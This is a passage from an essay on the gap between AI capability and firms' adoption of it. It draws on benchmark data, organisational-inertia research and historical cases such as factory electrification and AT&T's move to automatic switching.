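The typical user is far from that extreme, since 45 seconds at the same speed is about five minutes of human work. But many people have only five-minute jobs to hand over, and the agent itself ends many turns early. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice of approaches and 12 per cent were to ask for a missing password or permission. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells agents, and it warns against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

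### The gap before and after the cost of changing

None of these measures is what a firm would need in order to decide anything. It would need two numbers. Call the gross overhang, G, the extra value the firm would get if it used the technology as well as possible, compared with how it uses it now. Let C be everything the firm must spend to get there. The net overhang is what remains:

N = G − C, or zero if C is larger than G.

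A hypothetical insurer spends $10 million a year handling claims. Building AI into the whole process would cut that to $7 million, but at present a chatbot that drafts letters saves only $0.2 million. The insurer forgoes $2.8 million a year, or $11.2 million over its four-year planning horizon. To capture those savings, it would have to spend $9 million replacing its claims system, cleaning up its records and retraining its staff, plus $0.6 million a year on people to check the AI's decisions, for a total of $11.4 million over the four years. Going ahead would lose money, so the insurer's net overhang is zero, although more than a quarter of its yearly claims spending is in principle avoidable.

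| Case | Gross overhang over four years | Cost of closing it | Net overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $11.2m | $11.4m | $0 |
| A better model cuts the yearly cost of claims to $6.5m | $13.2m | $11.4m | $1.8m |
| Today's model, but reorganising costs $6m instead of $9m | $11.2m | $8.4m | $2.8m |

The better model raises the gross overhang by less than a fifth, but it raises the net overhang from zero to $1.8 million. Planning over five years instead of four would also make the project worthwhile, by $2 million, without any change in the technology. For a firm close to its threshold, a small change in either the technology or the planning period can therefore turn a sensible delay into a costly one.

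Griliches's corn farmers on the dry western plains were in the same position as the insurer. A count of the acres without hybrid seed would have shown a large overhang, but the seed was not profitable on the worse land. A technology partway up its S-curve normally has a large gross overhang. Only a positive net overhang that persists needs further explanation, such as ignorance or inertia.

### The argument for a sudden release

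Some writers on an AI overhang expect it to end abruptly, with firms catching up on years of postponed adoption at once. Their argument needs five premises.

1. Capability grows faster than use, so the gap widens.
2. Unused capability keeps. A firm that has waited can take up the latest tools without working through the earlier ones.
3. Many firms are waiting for the same reason.
4. That reason disappears, or something outweighs it, at about the same time for all of them.
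5. Firms can then absorb the technology quickly, however far behind they are.

METR's trend makes it plausible that the gap is widening for software work, but this is hard to establish because use is growing quickly too. Output from OpenAI's business customers rose about sevenfold in nine months. That output is counted in tokens, while METR measures capability in hours of task difficulty, and without a common unit nobody can show which is growing faster.

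There is good reason to think that a firm can leave a capability unused and still adopt it later. A firm that ignored the AI models of 2024 can rent those of 2026 immediately, and Mansfield found that railways that started converting to diesel later did so faster. But a firm that waits does not build up the other things it needs, such as usable records and staff who know where the tool fails. Sometimes the available technology also does not yet suit the firms that have not adopted it. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) recalls that farmers in the Wheat Belt took up tractors in the 1920s, while the Corn Belt needed another two decades. Early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs, and they spread more widely once manufacturers had made them more general. The Corn Belt may have looked like a case of overhang in 1930 because the tractor its farmers needed was not yet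 on sale.

The premises about a shared reason and a shared moment are doubtful for firms as different as an insurer and a builder. Adoption follows a drawn-out S-curve because firms have different thresholds for adopting. The fax machine is a partial exception, because its buyers were waiting for one another to buy. AI has also produced at least one simultaneous change, when use among ChatGPT Enterprise customers accelerated in early 2026 regardless of when they had bought it. But these customers had already decided to adopt, so the acceleration does not show that firms that had held back would move together.

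Most of the argument depends on firms absorbing AI quickly, and the size of the gap is not evidence that they will. A wider gap may mean that firms need a bigger reorganisation to close it. Moving from no AI to a claims process that agents run is a larger job than giving staff a chatbot, so the cost can grow along with the benefit.

### Heninger's search for precedents

Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for historical cases of a related effect and concluded that there were none. The worry was that if governments banned progress in AI for some years while computers went on improving, capabilities would leap forward when the ban ended. Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies, looking for a steady trend, a pause with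 an outside cause, and then rapid catching up that better inputs made possible.

The closest case to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped when war began in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend before progress paused again. Drivers needed several years to put an available engine into a car, perhaps because so few people were spending money on the problem. Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by spurts, but the pauses came from technical difficulties within each field. General industrial methods improved during the thirteen years of Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, so there is no sign that alcohol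 had suddenly become much cheaper. Readers discussing *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong raised the US navy between the wars as a possible case, but the conclusion that overhang is "uncommon" did not change.

Heninger's result is only indirect evidence against confident claims of sudden release. Heninger examined whether inventors catch up after something stops them from inventing. A firm that is late to AI does not need to invent anything, because it can buy an existing model, and records of top speed or cable capacity do not show how quickly ordinary users adopted the technology. Two of the reasons Heninger suggests for the result, that temporary bans tend to become permanent and that talent leaves a field under a ban, have little relevance to a firm that is merely slow. Another reason may apply to AI, which is that progress in an input can slow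 when one of its main customers drops out, so AI progress might slow if firms kept declining to use it.

### Whether the tests overstate what firms can use

On another view, much of the gap does not exist, and firms use less AI than benchmarks suggest they could because benchmarks overstate what the models can do.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR describes them as much cleaner than real paid work. It times people who have no prior context on the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's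 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the measurable speed-up is mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model against answers that a computer verifies.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how AI performs inside the companies that make it. At 80 per cent success, the estimated lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed internally, and 41 times those that Google's managed. Naam derived the estimates by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style hours, rather than using horizons that METR had measured, so the conversion may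 account for some of both gaps.

Even without the conversion, a large difference remains. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in October, its agents completed unaided about 46 per cent of the research tasks that its staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. This implies that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of about three hours or slightly less, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks and models differ. OpenAI's researchers know these tools as well as anyone and have little reason to avoid them. If they cannot get 27 hours of unaided work out of a model, an ordinary insurer's failure to do so is not a sign of slow adoption. The OpenAI figure was 23 per cent in March, so usable ability is growing fast, though from a lower base.

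Hospitals provide an older example of a product that did better in tests than in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A survey would have counted a hospital that turned it down as a slow adopter. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the general point that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

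### Capability or organisation

Informed people disagree about what holds an overhang open, and so about how fast it will close. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think slow processes will limit how quickly even very capable models have an effect. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also criticise people who stop at that observation instead of asking how to make trials faster.

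They call the opposing view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. On this view, a superintelligent system will remove the obstacles. Their summary is unflattering, but the position has a serious argument behind it. The insurer's $9 million goes on replacing software, cleaning up records and teaching staff, and AI is getting better at much of this work. If the same models that raise the gross overhang also lower the cost of closing it, the net overhang grows for both reasons, and firms that were right to wait last year could all find within a short period that the change is worth making. The past would then be a poor guide, because a diesel locomotive could not help a railway rebuild its repair shops.

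Anthropic provides some evidence of how fast a firm can move when it uses AI deeply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of the company. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic builds the tool, employs experts in it, and has few old systems to replace, so its case shows what a firm can do when it needs very little reorganisation. The disagreement is about other firms. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable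 by 2035, and objects mainly that this is the wrong question to ask about AI.

The two views predict different things about firms that have the same model. If organisation sets the pace of adoption, such firms should diverge, and each should deepen its use as it gains experience. If capability does, they should all speed up together when a better model arrives. There is some evidence for each so far. Claude Code users gave the tool more independence the longer they had used it, while use among ChatGPT Enterprise customers accelerated at the same time whatever their experience. Both findings come largely from people using a vendor's own product for tasks like writing and coding. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to trust to an agent, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise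 as producing it.

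## Organisational inertia: why established firms resist change

A firm shows organisational inertia in the strict sense when it knows about a technology, can pay for it and would gain from it even after allowing for the benefits of waiting, yet does not change. Its net overhang therefore stays positive. Other conditions can look the same from outside. An insurer that leaves its claims process alone may have managers who do not know what AI can do with a claim, or it may be unable to raise the money. Its managers may also have calculated that it is better to wait for cheaper tools, which can be sensible. Inertia is hard to show because outsiders rarely know what a change would cost a particular firm.

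In 2005, Gilbert distinguished two forms of inertia: resource rigidity, a failure to change what a firm spends money on, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how it does its work. An insurer with resource rigidity might never pay for an AI claims system, while one with routine rigidity might buy the system but still have staff retype its output into the old forms and send them to the same supervisor to sign. The two do not always occur together. When the internet threatened the newspapers Gilbert studied, they spent more freely but their routines became more rigid. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, ESCP business school's digest of a study that replicated and extended this research, describes Gilbert's work as influential but notes a number of limitations. Even so, the distinction is a good reason not to treat a large AI budget as proof that a firm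 has changed.

### Hannan and Freeman's argument

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the best-known theory of inertia in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). In their account, customers want reliability, meaning the same quality every time. Investors, regulators and courts want accountability, meaning that an organisation can show how it spent its money and why it made a decision. Hannan and Freeman assume that organisations without these qualities lose the support they depend on and tend to close.

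To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to keep the same structure from day to day, with the same people responsible for the same things under the same procedures. An insurer can defend refusing a claim in court because every handler follows a written procedure and a named supervisor signs each refusal. But these procedures also make it hard to change how the work is done.

Reorganising is also dangerous in itself, because the old procedures stop working before the new ones are dependable. During that period, an established organisation is about as vulnerable as a newly founded one. Organisations that keep their structure therefore tend to outlast those that keep changing it, whether or not anyone planned it.

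Inertia in established firms can result from their success. Suppose that 500 firms never reorganise and have a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, while another 500 reorganise constantly and have a 6 per cent chance. After twenty years, about 334 of the first group and 145 of the second survive, so the share of rigid firms has risen from half to 70 per cent, although no firm has become more rigid. If a technology that rewards reorganising then arrives, most of the existing firms will have survived by not reorganising.

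Later work put the argument into formal logic. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) proves that an organisation's risk of failure rises the longer a reorganisation lasts, and that changes to more significant parts of its structure raise the risk further. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are worse at foreseeing the effects of a change. Firms deciding how to rebuild their work around AI agents face roughly this difficulty. These results are theorems derived from assumptions, so they do not show that real firms behave this way.

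Hannan and Freeman call an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. An insurer might keep up easily with changes in insurance law but be far too slow for AI models whose time horizons double every few months. This definition is looser than the strict one because it includes insurers that may be right not to reorganise. The danger of reorganising is part of the cost of closing the overhang, and the theory explains why that cost is high for old, well-run firms. Such a firm is inert in the strict sense only if it fails to reorganise when the gain outweighs the cost, including that danger.

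### Age, size and the core

Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that inertia grows with age, because routines become easier to reproduce with practice, and with size. Small organisations should attempt change more often than large ones but also fail because of it more often. Inertia should be strongest in an organisation's core, which Hannan and Freeman define as its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy, and weaker in peripheral features. A chatbot that drafts letters is peripheral to an insurer, whereas letting AI agents decide claims would alter its core technology and lines of authority. The theory therefore predicts that firms will adopt AI quickly but deepen their use of it slowly.

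Early tests gave the theory partial support. Singh, House and Tucker (1986) followed voluntary social service organisations in Toronto and found that the theory fitted changes to core features, while more peripheral changes seemed to help organisations adapt. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) studied Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries and found that a major change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of closing, but that the extra risk then faded. Patent records also suggest that older firms move into new technical areas more slowly.

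However, organisations in trouble are more likely to reorganise, so some that closed after a change might have closed anyway. Age is also hard to interpret. As in the example of the thousand firms, old firms can be more rigid on average because more flexible ones have closed, even if no firm becomes more rigid with age.

The AI figures fit the prediction about the core, since few AI-using firms in North Carolina had changed their operations to support the technology. The evidence on size is mixed. Larger buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise had a smaller share of their staff using it, but in McKinsey's survey large companies were the ones that extended their use of agents. Large firms can spread the cost of a new system over more work, which may outweigh their greater rigidity.

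### When a firm's structure hides what is new

Hannan and Freeman explain why inertia is common but say little about how it operates inside a particular firm. Henderson and Clark (1990) offer one mechanism in *Architectural Innovation*, which distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit together. When a competitor introduces a portable fan, a maker of large ceiling fans already understands motors, blades and controls, but not how they interact when the motor sits beside the blade in a small housing.

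Once a standard design is established, firms stop thinking about the product's architecture, meaning how its components fit together, and build their knowledge of it into their organisation. At a fan maker, for example, the motor group and the blade group meet every week because the motor and the blade affect each other. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which fixes usually work. These habits save time, but they also lead engineers to miss signs that the connections between components have changed.

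Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask carrying the pattern touches the wafer, while a proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them, which prevents damage but makes the image depend on how precisely the machine holds the gap. Kasper treated its own proximity aligner as a slightly modified contact aligner. When users complained about accuracy, the firm blamed errors elsewhere in the users' production process, because these had caused most of the trouble with its contact machines. A Kasper team examined Canon's better proximity aligner and judged it "merely a copy". Kasper left the industry in 1981.

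Leading firms repeatedly lost most of their market share when the next generation of equipment arrived. Canon took 67 per cent of sales in proximity aligners but only 21 per cent in the next generation. Perkin-Elmer's share then fell from 78 per cent to 10, and GCA's from 55 per cent to 12. In nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the new generation, so resource rigidity cannot explain these losses. The effect of structure is clearest at GCA. Its engineers worked in groups organised by component, and few of them were responsible for how the parts interacted, which its rival Nikon had improved.

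Henderson and Clark had data on research costs and sales for every product between 1962 and 1986, but they reconstructed what firms had been thinking largely from interviews in 1987 and 1988, when everyone already knew which firms had lost. Kasper's manufacturing problems and several changes of top management may also help explain why it lost.

In the case of AI, the mechanism would work through the links between departments. Suppose an insurer's intake team tests whether a model reads forms correctly, and its fraud team tests whether the model spots suspicious claims. Both tests go well, so the insurer installs two tools. Yet the largest gain might come from settling small claims while the customer is still on the phone, which requires intake, fraud and payments to work as one step, and no team is responsible for testing that. Henderson and Clark studied product design, and only suggest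 that their idea might extend to functions such as marketing and finance.

### Polaroid's new skills and old business model

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, did develop digital imaging technology. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used its response to digital imaging to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. According to *Polaroid* (Davies, 2009), a set of MIT teaching slides that draws on their study, the company set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and digital imaging took more than 40 per cent of its research spending by 1989 and 66 per cent by 1996. The slides also report that its engineers made major technical breakthroughs.

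Polaroid's managers believed that a photography company earns almost all its money from film rather than cameras, as a razor company does from blades. Digital cameras use no film, and Polaroid did not launch one until 1996, at a price of roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 established products still brought in more than 90 per cent of revenue, and digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

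Beliefs about a firm's own strengths can have a similar effect. Danneels (2011) concluded that efforts to change at Smith Corona, the typewriter maker, depended on how the firm understood its own resources. But researchers differ on what went wrong at Polaroid. Kamal Munir, a researcher quoted in an article from Cambridge Judge Business School, thinks that with hindsight Polaroid would have curbed its creativity, because small technical decisions can have large effects on suppliers, production and finance. His view implies that Polaroid needed more control over its engineers, whereas Tripsas and Gavetti emphasise its managers' beliefs.

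With AI, a law firm that bills by the hour could face the same kind of problem as Polaroid. If a model drafts a contract in ten minutes, a partner who measures success in billable hours will count the time saved as a loss. The partner may be right as long as clients keep paying by the hour. Measuring success this way becomes inertia if clients start asking for fixed fees and the firm still judges the tool by hours billed.

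### Prior knowledge and existing customers

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which they call absorptive capacity, depends on what the firm already knows. They found that American manufacturers spent relatively more on their own research when outside science came in a form less suited to their needs. This fits the idea that firms do research partly so that they can follow other people's research. The argument implies that a firm that stops learning in a fast-moving field may later be unable to tell which developments matter, and so may never resume.

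Inertia can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. Some of the firms that told the Census Bureau they knew too little about AI may lack the knowledge because they never hired anyone who would have it. Chatbots have made it easier to learn about AI, since anyone can try one in plain language, but judging whether a model is accurate enough to decide insurance claims still takes people who know how to test it.

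Clayton Christensen attributes inertia to the demands of a firm's existing customers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes how the disk-drive maker Seagate had working prototypes of a smaller 3.5-inch drive in 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more storage for their money, not a smaller drive. Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals began selling 3.5-inch drives for portable computers in 1987, and Seagate entered the market a year later. Seagate's decision can be explained without ignorance or complacency, as a form of resource rigidity in which a firm invests in what its current customers want.

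An accountancy firm could make the same choice about AI. If its largest clients want a named partner on the phone, it has little reason to build a cheap automated service for market traders who have never been able to afford an accountant. Christensen's account predicts that new companies will serve the traders first and move on to larger clients as the service improves. The account would look wrong for AI if established firms' existing clients were the ones demanding automation.

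### The 95 per cent failure figure

The most widely quoted evidence that firms struggle to change around AI is that 95 per cent of their AI pilots fail. This figure comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by Project NANDA, which develops technical standards for AI agents at the MIT Media Lab. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reports that between January and June 2025, researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews with people from various organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. An early Fortune article (2025) instead reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

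Accounts of the report also differ on what the successful 5 per cent achieved. In Fortune's version, about 5 per cent of pilots brought rapid growth in revenue. According to a summary on pi.inc, 60 per cent of organisations evaluated AI systems built or bought for a particular business use, 20 per cent piloted one, and 5 per cent put one into production. If all three percentages have the same base, one in four organisations that ran a pilot reached production, a failure rate of 75 per cent.

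However, Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the report never specifies whether the 5 per cent is a share of all the organisations or only of those that ran pilots. Raynovich also quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who notes that the report counts a project as successful only if it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. So a pilot with a modest benefit would count as a failure. If the percentages rest on the 52 interviews and each interview covered a different organisation, 5 per cent is two or three organisations.

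Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) points out that NANDA may benefit from the idea that current approaches are failing and that better-connected agents would succeed, though it found no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. Raynovich also has an interest, as his firm, Futuriom, sells a database of company AI projects. The database's 130-odd successful cases do not rule out a 95 per cent failure rate, although he argues that they do. The firm went looking for successes, as he acknowledges, and there could be thousands of failures it did not record.

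Other surveys give higher success rates. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that 31 per cent of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, double the share a year earlier. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 25 per cent of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders involved in their companies' AI work said they had moved at least 40 per cent of their AI experiments into production. Both companies sell advice on adopting technology. Their figures and NANDA's measure different things, but all suggest that most experiments had not become part of normal work at the time of the surveys.

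Even a reliable failure rate would not measure inertia, because a firm that stops nine out of ten pilots may be learning cheaply what does not work. NANDA attributes most failures to fragile workflows and to tools that do not learn from their context. Fragile workflows could be a sign of routine rigidity, but a tool's inability to learn how a firm works is a fault in the product. A count of stopped pilots does not show which cause was responsible. Better evidence would record why each firm stopped its pilot and whether a similar firm made the same tool work.

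### Staff who use AI without approval

The same NANDA report has a more informative finding, though it rests on the same thin sample. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that workers at more than 90 per cent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval from the IT department, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. People in the trade call such unofficial use "shadow AI". One employee may be enough to put a company in the 90 per cent, so the figure does not show that such use is common within firms. But ignorance and lack of money are poor explanations for the missing subscriptions, because somebody at these companies knew what a chatbot could do and a subscription is cheap.

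The delay must lie between the staff who use the tools and the people who approve them. Some of it may be justified, since a personal account can expose customers' data. Some of it resembles the problem at GCA, where individual engineers had the skills but the organisation had no way of combining them. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argue that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. Firms seem to be responding. In Deloitte's survey, the share of workers with approved AI tools rose from under 40 per cent to about 60 per cent in a year.

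Managers do not seem to be the main obstacle. Digital Journal's *Just why are executives falling foul of 'shadow AI'?* reports a survey by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, in which 93 per cent of executives used unauthorised AI tools and 57 per cent of managers approved of their use. Cybernews has some interest in publishing alarming numbers, and the figures seem too high to describe executives in general. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* covers 3,000 office workers, but only those already familiar with AI tools.

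If the Cybernews figures are even roughly right, many managers let their staff use AI without changing the official procedure. They may not report this use because a manager who says AI has halved a team's work could lose half the team. The time saved then stays within the team, and the firm never learns which tasks it could reorganise. This explanation is speculative, but a firm could test it by promising that teams will keep the time they save and seeing whether managers then report more use.

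### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism can stall a firm's AI project after a successful trial, so the mechanisms are easier to tell apart by what should restart the project.

| Mechanism | How the stalled project looks | What should restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rigidity | The trial succeeds and nobody funds the next stage | A budget |
| Routine rigidity | The firm pays for the tool, and staff carry out all the old steps around it | Redesigned steps, with or without more money |
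| Structure that hides new links | Each department's tool works, but work passes between departments as slowly as before | A person or team responsible for the whole process |
| Beliefs about the business model | The tool works, and managers reject it because it does not earn money in the usual way | New leaders, or a different measure of success |
| Lack of prior knowledge | Nobody on the staff can tell a good tool from a bad one | Hiring or training before buying |
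| Existing customers | The largest clients do not want it, and people the firm has never served buy it elsewhere | A separate unit with its own customers |

A firm with many branches could test several of these explanations at once. It might give some branches more money, others a redesigned process and others neither, then compare how far each group had built AI into its work a year later. If money alone led branches to build AI into their work, resource rigidity would be the likely cause of the inertia. If the funded branches bought tools but kept working as before, the cause would be routine rigidity. Surveys that ask managers to name their barriers to AI are much weaker evidence, because a manager whose beliefs are the obstacle is unlikely to say so.

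### Inertia as a label for whatever failed

Calling a firm inert after it has failed can be misleading. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) found "limited evidence of inertia" at Kodak, the standard example of a company that ignored digital photography until too late. The study drew on internal documents, annual reports and press coverage from the 1960s to Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012, and on interviews with 27 of its decision-makers. As early as 1978, Kodak was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. The company invested heavily in digital research, sold dozens of digital products, set up separate digital units from the 1980s and hired two chief executives from outside with records in digital businesses. In the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the digital camera market.

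Kodak had therefore tried most of the remedies in the table and still failed. Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons. Kodak's leaders expected digital products to be as profitable as film. Nobody knew when customers would switch or which business model would work. The film business kept growing until the late 1990s, long after the first digital cameras, so each digital project looked poor beside the business it was meant to replace. A manager comparing the two in 1995 had reasonable grounds for backing film.

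The interviewees had worked at Kodak for an average of 24 years and had reason to remember their efforts kindly, but much of the evidence comes from documents written at the time. The definition of inertia matters more than this possible bias. Kodak invested in the new technology, so it clearly did not suffer from resource rigidity. But it expected the new business to earn what film had earned, which looks much like Polaroid's belief in the razor-and-blades model, and someone who counts mistaken beliefs as inertia could still call Kodak inert. A definition that covers both firms that did not invest and firms that invested with the wrong expectations fits almost any incumbent that lost.

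Advice on AI often treats resistance to it as a fault in the firm. *Is Your Organization Wired to Resist AI?*, a web page from the consultancy Gartner, attributes failed AI projects to "organizational entrenchment" and lists six types. One is structural inertia, another is the habit of blaming vendors, and a third includes making unrealistic demands for accuracy. A firm that stopped a pilot because the vendor's product made too many mistakes could therefore fit two of the types, even if it was right about the product. Gartner also recommends replacing leaders who resist. This scheme makes it hard to distinguish a leader's good reason for saying no from entrenchment.

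Researchers can test a claim of inertia by predicting what a firm will fail to do. For example, they could predict that an insurer with a funded AI claims system will still require the same approvals two years after introducing it, even though its own records show that the extra approvals catch almost no errors. If the insurer drops the approvals, the prediction is wrong. If it keeps them, and its records show no legal or contractual reason to, inertia becomes a much better explanation than caution.

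## Reorganisation costs and the value of waiting

A firm that decides not to adopt a technology that works may have weighed the costs and returns correctly. Most technologies require other spending before they become profitable, and a firm that reorganises around the wrong one cannot recover its money, so waiting can make sense. Some of the best-documented delays of this kind happened in factories that already had electric motors.

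### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A steam-powered factory ran off one engine, which turned long shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafting turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* that the first owners to buy large electric motors mostly put one where the engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

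This was a reasonable improvement. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, and the owner had to change only the front end of the system. But the shafts still wasted power through friction, and the machines still stood in rows beneath them.

The larger gains from electric power required a different kind of factory. Under "unit drive", each machine has its own motor, so the building needs no overhead shafts and can be light and single-storey. The machines can stand in the order the work reaches them, and the owner can alter one section without stopping the others. Electric power became profitable only after complementary investments in new buildings, new layouts and people who could design them.

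The economist Paul David used this history to make an argument about computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in factories until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. David attributed the delay largely to existing factories, which were built for water and steam, still worked, and would have been unprofitable to replace. Architects and engineers also had to work out how to design an electric factory for each industry, so for a long time few people knew how to build one.

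When American manufacturers did rebuild, productivity rose quickly. Output relative to labour and capital together had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of changes in power and in the labour market. Power had become much cheaper from about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years before, so any layout that saved labour was worth more.

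Sceptics have objected that electrification and computerisation have little in common, and David later answered them with further historical evidence. The comparison with AI is even weaker in one respect, because the things firms must replace do not last as long. A mill building lasts for generations, and Devine notes that some older plants were still turning line shafts with motors in the 1960s. An insurer's claims software and written procedures are also expensive to replace, but they have shorter lives. Factories took forty years, but that is a poor forecast for AI, even if the reason for the delay is similar.

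### AT&T and the telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose this case because the usual explanations for delay do not fit it. AT&T was the largest American employer, had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had known about automatic switching for decades.

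The operator's basic task was simply to plug a wire into a switchboard to join two lines, but nearly everything else AT&T did depended on her being there. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets from which the company billed its customers, looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and helped callers who were having trouble. Telephones, directories, prices and buildings were all designed around operators too. To automate the one task, AT&T had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial, find another way to record calls and get regulators to approve new prices. It even had to change how it numbered its customers, because people asked for an exchange by name and a dial has only numbers. It solved this by printing letters next to the numbers on the dial, so that callers could spell the start of the name.

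Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of why such a task resists piecemeal automation. Each of a firm's activities combines its own task with one shared task, which for AT&T was switching. The unit cost of an activity is

g = 1 − (α/2)(s + t) − βm

Here s is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if not, and t is defined likewise for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both is α. The last term is the benefit, β, of doing both tasks the same way, where m is 1 if people do both or machines do both, and 0 otherwise.

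With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the unit cost is 0.80 when people do everything. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 0.85, because the mismatch costs more than the machine saves. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50. Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating the shared task alone never pays, even if the machine is free. Automating everything may not pay either, because the firm must buy equipment for every task.

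The model assumes the benefit of matching and does not measure it at AT&T, but the evidence on jobs is consistent with that assumption. Feigenbaum and Gross followed 2,846 towns and cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 switched to dial before the 1940 census. After the switch, the number of operators fell by nearly half, the number of clerks and mechanics rose, and electrical engineers partly replaced electricians. The switch therefore changed jobs well beyond the switchboard, but this does not prove that the need for these other changes caused the delay.

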